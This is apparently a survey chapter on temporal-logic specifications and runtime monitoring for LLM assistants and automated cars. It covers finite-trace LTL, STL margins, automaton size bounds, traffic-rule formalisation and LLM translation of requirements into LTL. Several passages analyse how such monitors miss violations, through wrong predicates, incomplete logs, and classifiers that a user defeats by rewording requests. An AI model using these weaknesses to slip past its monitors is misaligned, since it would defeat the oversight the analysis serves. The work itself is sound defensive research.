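An assistant's sessions and plans usually end, so Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, adopt a version of LTL for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi describe this version in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The formulas look the same as in standard LTL, but "always" now means "up to the last position", and $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ is true only if a next position exists and $\varphi$ holds there.

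This change matters for $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,\textit{true}$, which requires every position to have a successor. All infinite traces satisfy it, but no finite trace does, because its last position has no successor.

The revocation rule has the same difficulty. Suppose a session consists of *send, revoke* and then ends, so the assistant has done nothing wrong. At the second position the formula requires $\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{send}$, which is false because there is no next position, so the finite version rejects the session. If the trace continues with endless *end* events instead, the infinite version accepts it. A designer who copies the formula from the infinite setting to the finite one would therefore report a violation whenever a session ends with a revocation.

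One repair is to allow for the end explicitly:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\textit{revoke} \Rightarrow (\neg\mathsf{X}\,\textit{true} \;\vee\; \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{send})\big)$$

Dropping the $\mathsf{X}$ gives an even simpler formula, $\mathsf{G}(\textit{revoke} \Rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{send})$. The two formulas are equivalent as long as each position records one event, because a revocation is then never also a send. If a position records everything that happened within one second, the shorter formula also forbids sending an email in the same second as the revocation, even if the email was sent first.

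De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually $\varphi$" and "eventually always $\varphi$", which differ on infinite traces, both mean only that $\varphi$ holds at the last position when the trace is finite. The formula $\mathsf{G}(\textit{request} \Rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{answer})$ is still useful on finite traces, where it means that the assistant answers every request before the trace ends.

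LTL on finite traces also cannot express some patterns that an automaton can easily recognise. De Giacomo and Vardi's simplest example is "the trace has even length", which no finite-trace LTL formula can express, although a two-state automaton can recognise it by switching state at every event. A more practical example is a rule that the assistant must write a log entry at every second step and may also write one in between. Regular expressions can describe such patterns, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and", and adding these operators means that answering some questions about the expressions takes an extremely large amount of computation.

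De Giacomo and Vardi's solution is a logic that puts regular expressions inside temporal formulas. It can describe everything that finite automata can, and deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. Two industrial languages, Intel's ForSpec and the standard PSL, had already added regular expressions to LTL for infinite traces.

### Signals and margins

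Pnueli meant his framework to cover physical systems too, provided that they change in discrete steps. But a car's distance from an obstacle varies continuously, and a yes-or-no predicate such as *too close* discards most of the information. Signal temporal logic, or STL, keeps the numbers. Its traces are signals, meaning quantities that vary over time, and its basic predicates compare a quantity with a threshold. Seshia and colleagues use it to write the requirement on the emergency brake:

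$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{moving} \Rightarrow \textit{dist} > \Delta)$$

While the car is moving, its distance from every object must exceed $\Delta$. The condition on movement lets the car park close to a wall.

Besides a verdict, STL can give a number, which its users call robustness and which one can think of as a margin. A positive margin means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative margin means that it doesn't. At zero it could be either. Write $\rho(\varphi, i)$ for the margin of $\varphi$ at position $i$. Then

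$$\rho(f > c,\; i) = f_i - c \qquad\qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\; i) = -\rho(\varphi, i)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\; i) = \min\{\rho(\varphi,i),\, \rho(\psi,i)\} \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\; i) = \max\{\rho(\varphi,i),\, \rho(\psi,i)\}$$

$$\rho(\mathsf{G}\,\varphi,\; i) = \min_{j \ge i} \rho(\varphi, j) \qquad\qquad \rho(\mathsf{F}\,\varphi,\; i) = \max_{j \ge i} \rho(\varphi, j)$$

The margin of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' margins, and the margin of an "always" formula is the smallest margin at any moment it covers. A true-or-false predicate, such as *moving*, has margin $+\infty$ when true and $-\infty$ when false. Since $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ means $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$, the margin of an implication is $\max\{-\rho(\varphi,i),\, \rho(\psi,i)\}$.

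Suppose the car keeps moving, $\Delta$ is 5 metres, and four measurements of the distance give 12, 8, 5.5 and 6 metres. Because *moving* is true throughout, its negation has margin $-\infty$, so the margin of the implication at each step is the distance minus 5, which gives 7, 3, 0.5 and 1. The smallest is 0.5, so the margin of the whole rule is 0.5 metres. If every measurement were wrong by less than half a metre, the verdict would still be correct.

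The margin depends only on the worst measurement. A car that comes within 5.5 metres of a lorry once gets the same margin as one that drives 5.5 metres behind a lorry for an hour, though most people would call the second car's driving more dangerous. The calculation also covers only the recorded moments. The distance could have dropped to 4.9 metres and risen again between the third and fourth measurements.

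A worse problem appears when the formula combines different quantities. In the calculation above, *moving* was simply true or false. It would be natural to write it as $\textit{speed} > 0$, since the car measures its speed anyway. The margin at each step is then

$$\max\{-\textit{speed},\; \textit{dist} - 5\}$$

which compares a speed with a distance. The result depends on the units. Two cars that are both breaking the rule illustrate this, with distances always in metres:

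| Car | Speed | Distance | Margin with speed in m/s | Margin with speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) | 1 m | $\max\{-2, -4\} = -2$ | $\max\{-7.2, -4\} = -4$ |
| B | 3 m/s (10.8 km/h) | 2.5 m | $\max\{-3, -2.5\} = -2.5$ | $\max\{-10.8, -2.5\} = -2.5$ |

Car B commits the worse violation if speed is measured in metres per second, but car A does if it is measured in kilometres per hour. Both margins are negative in either unit, so the verdict doesn't change, but a program that searches for the worst violation would pick a different car depending on the unit. The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical value, say 10 metres per second for speed and 5 metres for distance. This removes the units, but someone still has to choose the typical values, and the ranking depends on that choice.

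Writing *moving* as a comparison also weakens the verdict for a stationary car. A car stopped 3 metres from a wall satisfies the rule, but its margin is $\max\{0, -2\} = 0$.

### Amounts, recipients and clocks

The transfer cap, which limits the assistant to transferring 500 euros to any one recipient in a day, causes a different difficulty. An automaton can enforce the cap for Ana alone with one state for each possible total. In whole cents, the permitted totals run from 0 to 50,000, so it needs 50,001 states and one more for a violation. For Ana and Ben together, it has to track both totals, which makes about 2.5 billion combinations. If new recipients can appear at any time, no finite number of states is enough. LTL has the same limitation, because each formula contains a fixed, finite list of predicates.

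A programmer would solve this with a table that stores a running total for each recipient. Logics for such rules need some equivalent of that table. First-order temporal logic provides part of it. Its predicates take data as arguments, and its formulas can contain "for all" ($\forall$) and "there exists" ($\exists$). For example, "the assistant never pays the same invoice twice" is

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall x\,\big(\textit{pay}(x) \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{pay}(x)\big)$$

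for infinite traces. This one line covers all invoices, including those that nobody has issued yet. Checking it requires a growing list of the invoices already paid. The rule on personal data also fits:

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall p\,\forall b\,\big(\textit{email}(p,b) \wedge \textit{personal}(b) \Rightarrow \textit{approved}(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the email's recipient and $b$ is its body. Using the logic requires some way to decide whether $\textit{personal}(b)$ is true.

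"For all" and "there exists" cannot add up amounts, so the cap needs either an operator for sums or a stored counter. Suppose that the counter $\textit{total}(p)$ starts at zero, increases by the amount of each transfer to $p$ and returns to zero at midnight. Then the rule is $\mathsf{G}\,\forall p\,(\textit{total}(p) \le 500)$, which only compares the counter with the cap.

The words "in a day" refer to a clock, which LTL does not have. Pnueli mentioned in 1977 that one might ask whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but he left such questions aside. Metric temporal logic answers them by attaching time intervals to the operators. The rule that the brakes must engage within half a second of an alarm becomes

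$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{alarm} \Rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\,\textit{brake})$$

where the interval is in seconds. STL allows the same intervals, so it can combine deadlines with distances. If positions in the trace are exactly a tenth of a second apart, ordinary LTL can express the deadline as "*brake* now, or at the next position, or at the one after that", up to five positions ahead. With a position every millisecond, the formula would have to cover 500 positions ahead, so the interval is also a useful abbreviation.

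A rule that uses a clock must also define "in a day". Suppose the assistant transfers 300 euros to Ana at 11 p.m. and 250 at 1 a.m. If the cap applies to calendar days, both transfers are allowed because the counter resets at midnight. If it applies to any 24-hour period, the second transfer breaks the rule. A metric operator that looks back over the interval $[0,24]$, in hours, expresses the second version. Checking this version takes more storage, because a program must keep the amount and time of each recent transfer, not just a running total, to determine which amounts have expired.

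### How large the automata become

People often write rules as formulas because formulas are short and easy to combine. A program then translates the formulas into automata, which are easy to run on a trace. For safety properties, the most useful translation is an automaton that recognises bad prefixes. A program can run this automaton alongside the system and check only that the automaton never reaches the *violated* state.

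The translation can be very expensive. Kupferman and Vardi, who published their results in a journal article in 2001, proved bounds for automata that recognise all the bad prefixes of a property:

| The safety property is given as | Worst-case size of an automaton for all its bad prefixes |
|---|---|
| a nondeterministic Büchi automaton of size $n$ | $2^{\Theta(n)}$ |
| an LTL formula of length $n$ | between $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$ and $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |

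The symbols $\Theta$, $\Omega$ and $O$ leave out constant factors. $\Omega$ marks a lower bound, $O$ an upper bound, and $\Theta$ both. In a nondeterministic automaton, an event can lead to several possible next states, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one way of choosing them succeeds. A prefix is bad if none of the states the automaton could be in after reading it allows an acceptable continuation, so checking a prefix requires keeping track of all these states. An automaton with $n$ states has $2^n$ sets of states, which gives the exponential in the first row. Translating an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton can already cause an exponential increase, and tracking sets of that automaton's states adds a second one, which gives the double exponential.

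An example from Kupferman and Vardi, adapted here to the assistant, shows why a cleverer construction can't avoid this. Suppose the assistant has $n$ tools and the user can ask it to try something else. Immediately after the first such request, the assistant must use a tool it has not used before. If it has already used all $n$ tools when the request comes, the trace is already a bad prefix because no unused tool is left, even though the assistant has not yet done anything wrong. To detect this immediately, the automaton must record which tools the assistant has used, and there are $2^n$ possible sets, which is over a million for 20 tools.

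The violation becomes obvious after one more event, when either the assistant reuses a tool or the user repeats the request. A nondeterministic automaton with about $2n$ states can recognise these longer prefixes. It chooses one tool in advance and checks that the assistant uses that tool both before and right after the request. If the assistant reuses a tool, at least one choice succeeds. A few extra states cover the repeated request.

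For the LTL bound, Kupferman and Vardi replace the $n$ tools with all binary strings of length $n$. There are $2^n$ such strings and therefore $2^{2^n}$ sets of them. For $n = 5$, that is 32 strings and more than four billion sets. The lower bound contains a square root because the length of the formula that describes the rule is proportional to $n^2$.

These numbers matter less for a program that only follows one trace, because it doesn't have to build all the states in advance. It needs only 20 bits to record which of 20 tools the assistant has used. A doubly exponential number of states is still a problem, because the number of bits then grows exponentially.

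Kupferman and Vardi also found that one can often avoid the large automaton. They call an automaton tight if it accepts all bad prefixes, and fine if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every trace that violates the property. A fine automaton still detects every violation, but perhaps a few steps late. They showed that for most natural formulas, a fine automaton is no harder to build than the standard Büchi automaton, whose size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. They left open whether this holds for all safety formulas in LTL.

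The difficulty lies in formulas that hide what they mean. Suppose every event is either $a$ or $b$, and consider

$$\neg\big((\mathsf{F}\,a \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,b) \;\vee\; (\mathsf{F}\,b \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a)\big)$$

The part in brackets holds exactly when both $a$ and $b$ occur, because at least one of them must occur infinitely often. The whole formula therefore means "only $a$ occurs, or only $b$ occurs", and a trace violates it as soon as it contains both. But a program that checks the formula piece by piece waits to confirm that something happens infinitely often, which no finite prefix can show. Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas pathologically safe and did not expect them to be common in practice.

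*On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, by Kupferman and Lampert, reported that difficult formulas occur in practice and solved the open problem by showing that every LTL safety formula of length $n$ has a fine automaton with at most $2^{O(n)}$ states. The construction starts with a Büchi automaton for the violations, which has to visit certain marked states infinitely often, and adds a counter for these visits. Kupferman and Lampert proved that once the number of visits exceeds a fixed bound, the prefix must be bad, so a program never has to wait for infinitely many visits. The time it takes to reach the bound depends on the trace.

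On finite traces, formulas about the past can express the same properties as formulas about the future. De Giacomo (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, reports that translating past formulas into deterministic automata takes exponentially less computation than translating future ones. But converting one kind into the other also takes a lot of computation, so a rule must be written about the past from the start to get this benefit.

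These bounds are worst cases, and the revocation rule needs only three states. Still, Watanabe and colleagues mention the risk of very large automata as a drawback of learning formulas from examples and then planning with them. Their own method learns an automaton directly.

### Comparing the languages

Checking one finished recording is usually much easier than checking every trace that a system could produce, so the table separates the two.

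| Language | What it can express | Checking one finished recording | Checking every trace of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automaton | Patterns that need a fixed amount of memory, including "every second step" | One table lookup per event | Time grows with the size of the model times the size of the automaton |
| LTL | Order and repetition of yes-or-no predicates on infinite traces | Conclusive only if the recording settles the formula | PSPACE-complete for finite models; time can grow exponentially with the formula |
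| LTL on finite traces | Order of predicates in runs that end, but not "even length" | Time grows with the length of the formula times the length of the trace | PSPACE-complete for finite models |
| Metric temporal logic | Deadlines and time windows | Cheap, but the program must store recent events | With fixed time steps, similar to LTL on longer formulas; over continuous time, no algorithm handles the full language |
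| STL | Deadlines and measured quantities, with a margin | Cheap, but only as good as the measurements | No general algorithm for systems that change continuously |
| First-order temporal logic, with counters or sums | Rules about any number of recipients, invoices and amounts | Possible for many rules, but storage can grow with the data | No general algorithm |

Designers can often use a simpler language by computing part of the rule in ordinary code. For the transfer cap, a small program can keep the totals and set a predicate *over_cap* to true when any of them exceeds 500 euros. The rule is then $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{over\_cap}$, an invariant that any of these languages can express. The formula is trivial to check, but it represents the cap correctly only if the code that keeps the totals is correct. If that code resets them at midnight in the wrong time zone, the assistant can exceed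 the cap without violating the formula.

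## From an informal requirement to a set of safe traces

"Keep a safe distance" takes one line in any of the languages above that can compare numbers, but someone must first decide how many metres are safe, which exceptions apply and what the car records. Two competent engineers can decide these differently and so permit different traces.

### How many metres are safe

German road traffic law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) formalises such a rule in two steps. Codification gives the rule a logical form, and concretization specifies what each predicate means.

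Codification is quick here. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, built a system in which a language model suggests manoeuvres to an automated car and a separate calculation checks them. They write the distance rule, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{precedes} \Rightarrow \textit{gap} > d_{\text{safe}})$$

where *precedes* is true when there is a vehicle ahead. Concretization takes more thought. They use the formula

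$$d_{\text{safe}} \;=\; v\,t_d \;+\; \frac{v^2}{2b} \;-\; \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

in which $v$ is the car's speed, $t_d$ its reaction time and $b$ the hardest braking it can manage. $v_{\text{lead}}$ and $b_{\text{lead}}$ are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the distance the car covers before it reacts, the second is its braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead.

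Lin and colleagues set the reaction time to 0.4 seconds and the following car's braking to 6 m/s², and assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is $8 + 33.3 - 25 = 16.3$ metres. Raising only the reaction time to one second increases the distance to 28.3 metres, and raising only the lead vehicle's braking to 10 m/s² increases it to 21.3 metres. A car that follows at a constant 20 metres obeys the first version of the rule and breaks the other two, although all three come from the same sentence of law.

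The formula can give a negative distance. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 20 m/s, the result is about −12.7 metres, so the formula permits any gap. This is correct under the assumptions, because the faster vehicle needs 25 metres to stop and the car needs only 12.3. It is no longer correct if the faster vehicle hits a fallen tree and stops within two metres. The braking limit in the specification is therefore an assumption about the environment.

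Other measures of distance would also fit the rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS safety distance but notes that time-to-collision would also work. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) includes both kinds of requirement for a self-parking car. The planned path must stay, for example, one second from a collision, or one metre from every obstacle. The two tests can give different results. A car moving towards a pillar at 0.5 m/s from 0.8 metres away has 1.6 seconds left, so it passes the time test and fails the distance test. At 3 m/s and 2 metres away, it has 0.67 seconds left, so the results are reversed.

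### Exceptions

The law requires the distance to be "generally" large enough. A paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) treats "generally" as one of the terms that need a definition, because it allows for exceptions such as convoys and vehicles moving off after waiting in traffic. Nobody has a complete list of these exceptions, so the paper uses two approximations. The broad one covers every situation in which the rule might apply, so a car that keeps its distance in all of them has certainly obeyed the law. The narrow one covers only clear cases, such as vehicles outside a convoy travelling at more than 10 m/s, so a car that follows too closely in one of them has certainly broken the law. A car that follows too closely at 8 m/s may get neither verdict, which seems better than a verdict with no basis in the law.

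Cut-ins need another exception. If a van pulls in ten metres ahead of a car at 72 km/h, the gap drops below 16.3 metres at once and the formula counts a violation, although the car has done nothing. Lin and colleagues leave this complication out of their formula for simplicity. One way to include it is to give the car three seconds to fall back:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\textit{precedes} \wedge \neg\mathsf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\textit{cut\_in} \;\Rightarrow\; \textit{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

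Here $\mathsf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some point in the last three seconds". The exception creates its own loophole, because the car never has to restore the gap in dense traffic where someone cuts in every few seconds.

Rules that are reasonable separately can also conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s behind another vehicle. They calculated that slowing down in the same lane would avoid a collision over the next 2.5 seconds. But the car was already going too fast to stop in time by braking smoothly if the other vehicle braked suddenly. It could obey the distance rule only by breaking a second rule, which forbids abrupt braking without reason. Lin and colleagues had provided for this by counting abrupt braking as justified whenever the car carries out its emergency plan, which in this test brought the car to a standstill.

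### What the log contains

A specification is checked against recorded traces, so the result also depends on how often the car records its state. Lin and colleagues use steps of 0.04 seconds in one evaluation and 0.1 seconds in the junction test. Suppose two vehicles travel at the same speed and the one ahead starts braking at 8 m/s² just after a log entry. If the car behind does not react, the gap shrinks by 16 centimetres in 0.2 seconds and by 4 metres in a full second. An engineer who logs once a second would therefore have to add about four metres to the threshold to cover the time between entries. The log would still miss a motorcycle that cuts in and out again between two entries.

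More frequent entries do not help if the log leaves out the quantity that matters. Here are two runs of a car whose log contains only its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

| Time | Speed in both logs | Gap in both logs | What happened in run 1 | What happened in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14 m/s | 30 m | Nobody is beside the car | A cyclist is beside the car |
| 2 s | 14 m/s | 30 m | Nobody is beside the car | The car's mirror hits the cyclist |
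| 3 s | 14 m/s | 30 m | Nobody is beside the car | The cyclist lies on the road |

A full execution $t$ leaves behind a log $h(t)$. If $h(t_1) = h(t_2)$, every specification of permitted logs must either permit both $t_1$ and $t_2$ or forbid both, however expressive its language. Forbidding both would mean forbidding ordinary driving. The designer can separate them only by recording more, such as the distance to objects at the side. The assistant has the same problem if its log contains the recipient of each email but not the body. Missing records are also a problem in tests of language-model agents.

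The car's log may also come from the same network that made the mistake. Network B from the braking example does not detect the obstacle against the low sun. If *precedes* depends on what the network detects, rather than on the actual vehicles the rule was meant to cover, it is false throughout the approach. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so the car satisfies the distance rule until it crashes.

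*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) starts from this difficulty. A monitor that works from camera images never has access to the true state $x$, so it cannot compute the margin $\rho$ of a formula exactly. The paper asks instead for a lower bound $\hat\rho$ that is correct with a chosen probability:

$$\Pr\big(\hat\rho \le \rho(\varphi, x, t)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

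With $\alpha = 0.05$, the true margin may fall below the reported one at most 5% of the time. To calibrate such a bound, the developers need recordings of both the images and the true states, so someone still has to measure the real distances.

### Specifying the car instead of the network

The distance rule refers to gaps and speeds, not pixels. Seshia and colleagues prefer requirements of this kind because they consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how anyone would specify "a car", when the only standard is what people recognise as one. By contrast, people who disagree about whether the car came within five metres of a wall can measure the distance.

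This does not apply to every use of a neural network. Seshia and colleagues also discuss a network that decides on loan applications. That network is the whole system, so no surrounding machine supplies a physical goal, and people disagree about what counts as a good decision. A network that sorts lists of numbers, by contrast, has a complete specification (the output must contain the same numbers in increasing order), so the difficulty of specifying good behaviour comes from the task rather than from the use of a network.

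People can still specify some properties of a perception network, most commonly local robustness, which requires every picture within a small distance $\beta$ of a given picture $x$ to receive the same label as $x$. This property is precise, and programs can check it for small networks, but it does not require the label to be right. A network that reports an empty road for every picture is perfectly robust, yet a car relying on it would hit obstacles. Seshia and colleagues conclude that robustness alone is not enough and has to be tied to the application. They suggest varying features of the scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and generating pictures from the resulting scenes.

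The system-level approach also has a drawback, because large systems are too complicated to verify in one piece, and verifying them part by part normally requires a specification for each part. Comparing a perfect classifier with one that is always wrong only guides the search for failures and does not provide a specification for the network. A company that buys a detector from a supplier can't put "the car keeps its distance" into the contract, because that also depends on the brakes.

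### Detected objects as events

Bensalem and colleagues developed a compromise in FOCETA, a European research project whose test cases were self-parking cars and a pump for anaesthetic drugs. They describe a network by its outputs and ignore its internal values. Each step of the trace contains a set of facts, for instance that the detector found a road sign with confidence 0.93 inside a certain rectangle of the picture. Specifications are formulas of first-order temporal logic over these facts. Bensalem and colleagues regard leaving out the internals as an advantage, since nobody yet understands well how networks classify objects.

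Their language can also describe the detector itself. One requirement is that it must find every pedestrian within $X$ metres, at almost the right position:

$$\forall y\,\Big(\textit{pedestrian}(y) \wedge \textit{dist}(y) \le X \;\Rightarrow\; \exists z\,\big(\textit{detected}(z) \wedge |\textit{pos}(z) - \textit{pos}(y)| \le \varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

Here $y$ ranges over the real objects around the car and $z$ over the objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians. The formula takes *pedestrian* as given, which avoids the problem that Seshia and colleagues thought nearly impossible to solve. In a simulator, the program that places the people has their positions. For recorded drives, human labellers can identify the pedestrians. On a public road nobody has a list of the real pedestrians, so nobody can evaluate the formula there.

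The formula rules out missed pedestrians but not false detections, so a detector that reports a person at every point in space satisfies it. A single detection also counts for two people if both stand within $\varepsilon$ of it.

For rules of the road, Bensalem and colleagues use a threshold to turn the detector's confidence into a yes-or-no predicate. In their example, a stop sign counts only if the network is at least 90% confident. A car whose network recognises every stop sign with confidence 0.89 can therefore drive past all of them without breaking the rule. A lower threshold would make it stop for advertisements that look like signs.

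In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a perception component also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and that it report "unknown" when those conditions fail. A specification can then treat "unknown" as a separate case, for example by requiring the car to slow down.

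### Predicates that are sometimes wrong

The assistant's rule on emails depends on the predicate $\textit{personal}(b)$, which a fallible classifier, often another language model, has to decide. The formula permits one set of traces if *personal* has its ordinary meaning and another if it means whatever the classifier outputs. A program that checks the formula can only use the second set.

The consequences of wrongly judging a predicate true depend on where it appears in the formula. The rule forbids personal emails to unapproved recipients. If the classifier labels a lunch invitation as personal by mistake, it can raise a false alarm. But a violation can be missed if a faulty list marks a stranger as approved, because the rule allows any email to an approved recipient.

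Small error rates add up over a long trace. Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

so about 39% of entirely harmless sessions would be reported as violations. With 200 steps it is 87%. To keep the figure for 50 steps at 5%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.1%. A classifier that looks excellent on single emails can therefore be nearly useless for judging whole sessions, since one bad step is enough to put a trace outside the permitted set.

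Independence is a strong assumption. If one user's email signature triggers the classifier, that user may get dozens of false alarms while others get none. With the same 1% rate per step, 50-step sessions average 0.5 false alarms each, but the share of sessions with at least one can be anywhere from 1%, if every step in the affected sessions is a false alarm, to 50%, if no session contains more than one.

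Missed violations add up as well. If the classifier misses 10% of emails that contain personal data, and the assistant leaks data in ten separate emails, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is about 65%, again assuming independence. The chance is probably higher for someone who rewords a request until it succeeds. A lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and the right setting depends on what happens after an alarm.

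### Translating requirements into formulas

Few people who know what a system should do can write temporal logic, so researchers have long tried to automate the translation of natural-language requirements into it. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common method and outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

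*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested current language models with a few examples in the prompt and no special training. The models translated most of the benchmark perfectly or nearly so within a few attempts. They did well when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span, even if people had rated it as hard. But they repeatedly failed on a few requirements, and for one of these they often reversed the "if … then".

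Reversing the implication is a serious mistake. The requirement "if there is an alarm, the car brakes" is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{alarm} \Rightarrow \textit{brake})$. A car that never brakes, even when there is an alarm, satisfies the reversed formula $\mathsf{G}(\textit{brake} \Rightarrow \textit{alarm})$. A syntax checker would not catch the mistake, because both formulas are well formed.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) builds stronger checks into the translator. The system takes the requirement and definitions of the predicates. A neural network first rewrites the requirement in a restricted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and a fixed program converts this into LTL. A checking tool then tests whether at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. A formula that fails either test is almost certainly a mistranslation, since it forbids every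 trace or none. A repair program then tries to fix it with small edits.

Training also used these tests. The network earned a reward when the converter could read its output and the output passed both tests, and it lost some reward for every repair. Without this training, the share of correct translations fell by more than 30% in relative terms. With it, 86% of the formulas passed both tests, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. The reversed braking rule, for example, passes because some traces satisfy it and others violate it, even though it is not equivalent to the intended rule. The network was trained from Flan-T5-XL, an old and fairly small language model, so the 28% is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The gap between the two figures matters more, because the reward did not depend on whether a formula had the right meaning.

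*LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap with small models that can run on local hardware. Its best variants restrict the model's output to grammatical formulas and supply relevant examples:

| Model | Well-formed formulas | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B with every aid | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with its best combination of aids | 92.8% | 67.1% |

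The aids brought both models to the same level of grammar, but the larger one was right far more often.

"Correct" here means logically equivalent to a formula that an expert wrote. A program can decide this if both formulas use the same predicates. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains that this check can fail when the translator invents predicate names from the wording of a request. One formula may then contain *revoked* and the other *access_withdrawn*, with no shared model of the system to determine whether they mean the same thing. The paper uses another language model as the judge, so its evaluation is fallible.

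People are not reliable at checking specifications either. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL formulas would keep a player in a simple capture-the-flag game out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve what they were shown, so they did worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones, and approving an invalid specification is the more dangerous mistake. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that tools do not protect against misunderstanding, because they apply a formula even if the person who wrote it has misunderstood what it means.

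Even specialists make such slips. Bensalem and colleagues explain in English that, under their stop-sign rule, if the car is not stopped, then no stop sign has been identified in the last 0.3 seconds. But the car breaks the accompanying formula if it identified a sign *more* than 0.3 seconds ago and has not stopped since. A car that sees a sign and drives on therefore breaks only the English rule after 0.1 seconds, and only the formula five seconds later, when the sign is far behind. The formula is probably closer to what they wanted, but it requires the car to stop within 0.3 seconds of first seeing the sign. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes more than three seconds to stop.

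Another of their requirements allows the detector to miss an object in at most one of every $X$ frames. The formula requires that, whenever the detector misses an object, it was right in each of the previous $X-1$ frames. If $X$ is 10 and the only miss in an hour occurs in frame 3, the formula is false, because most of the nine previous frames do not exist and the logic treats a statement about a nonexistent frame as false. The revocation rule has the same problem at the end of a finite trace.

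Zheng and colleagues recommend checking generated specifications against both the original requirements and the observed behaviour of the system. An easy first step is to write a few short traces that obviously satisfy or violate the requirement, such as one in which a car never brakes, and evaluate the formula on them before using it for anything else.

### Learning the rule from examples

Another approach infers the formula from recorded behaviour instead of from a sentence, but recordings of acceptable behaviour alone do not determine a unique formula. Let $D$ be the set of recorded traces, all of them acceptable. Every set $P$ with $D \subseteq P$ is consistent with the recordings, from $D$ itself, which forbids every unrecorded trace, to the set of all traces, which forbids nothing. If the smallest gap in a hundred recorded drives was 30 metres, the rule might be "more than 29 metres",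 "more than $d_{\text{safe}}$" or "never reverse". Adding a forbidden drive with a gap of 3 metres rules out "never reverse" if the car did not reverse in that drive, but it leaves every threshold between 3 and 30 metres possible.

Learning programs therefore need a further criterion for choosing a formula, usually that it be the shortest one that fits. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) applies this criterion to recordings with sensor errors. The method assumes that each recording differs from what really happened in at most $k$ places, and lists all the traces within that distance. It then searches for the smallest formula that fits at least one of these traces for each recording, with a limited share of exceptions.

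They tested the method on an air-conditioning system whose true rule was that, whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\textit{hot} \wedge \textit{occupied}) \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\textit{ac}\big)$$

In three of four tests, the program learned $\mathsf{G}(\textit{ac} \Rightarrow \textit{occupied})$. This rule reverses the implication, as the language models did, and also omits the temperature and the delay. A system that never switches on the air conditioning satisfies it, however hot the room becomes.

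In a second experiment with six common patterns, the method recovered part of the temporal structure in five, and an older method did worse. But none of the six learned formulas was equivalent to the true one. For the pattern "$x_0$ never happens", the method learned "$x_0$ does not happen at the first step". If $x_0$ were a collision, the learned rule would permit any collision after the first step of the drive. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

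Demonstrations can also contain behaviour that the rule should exclude. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of one evaluation because many human drivers in their recordings broke them. A program that learned its distance rule from those drivers would learn to follow too closely.

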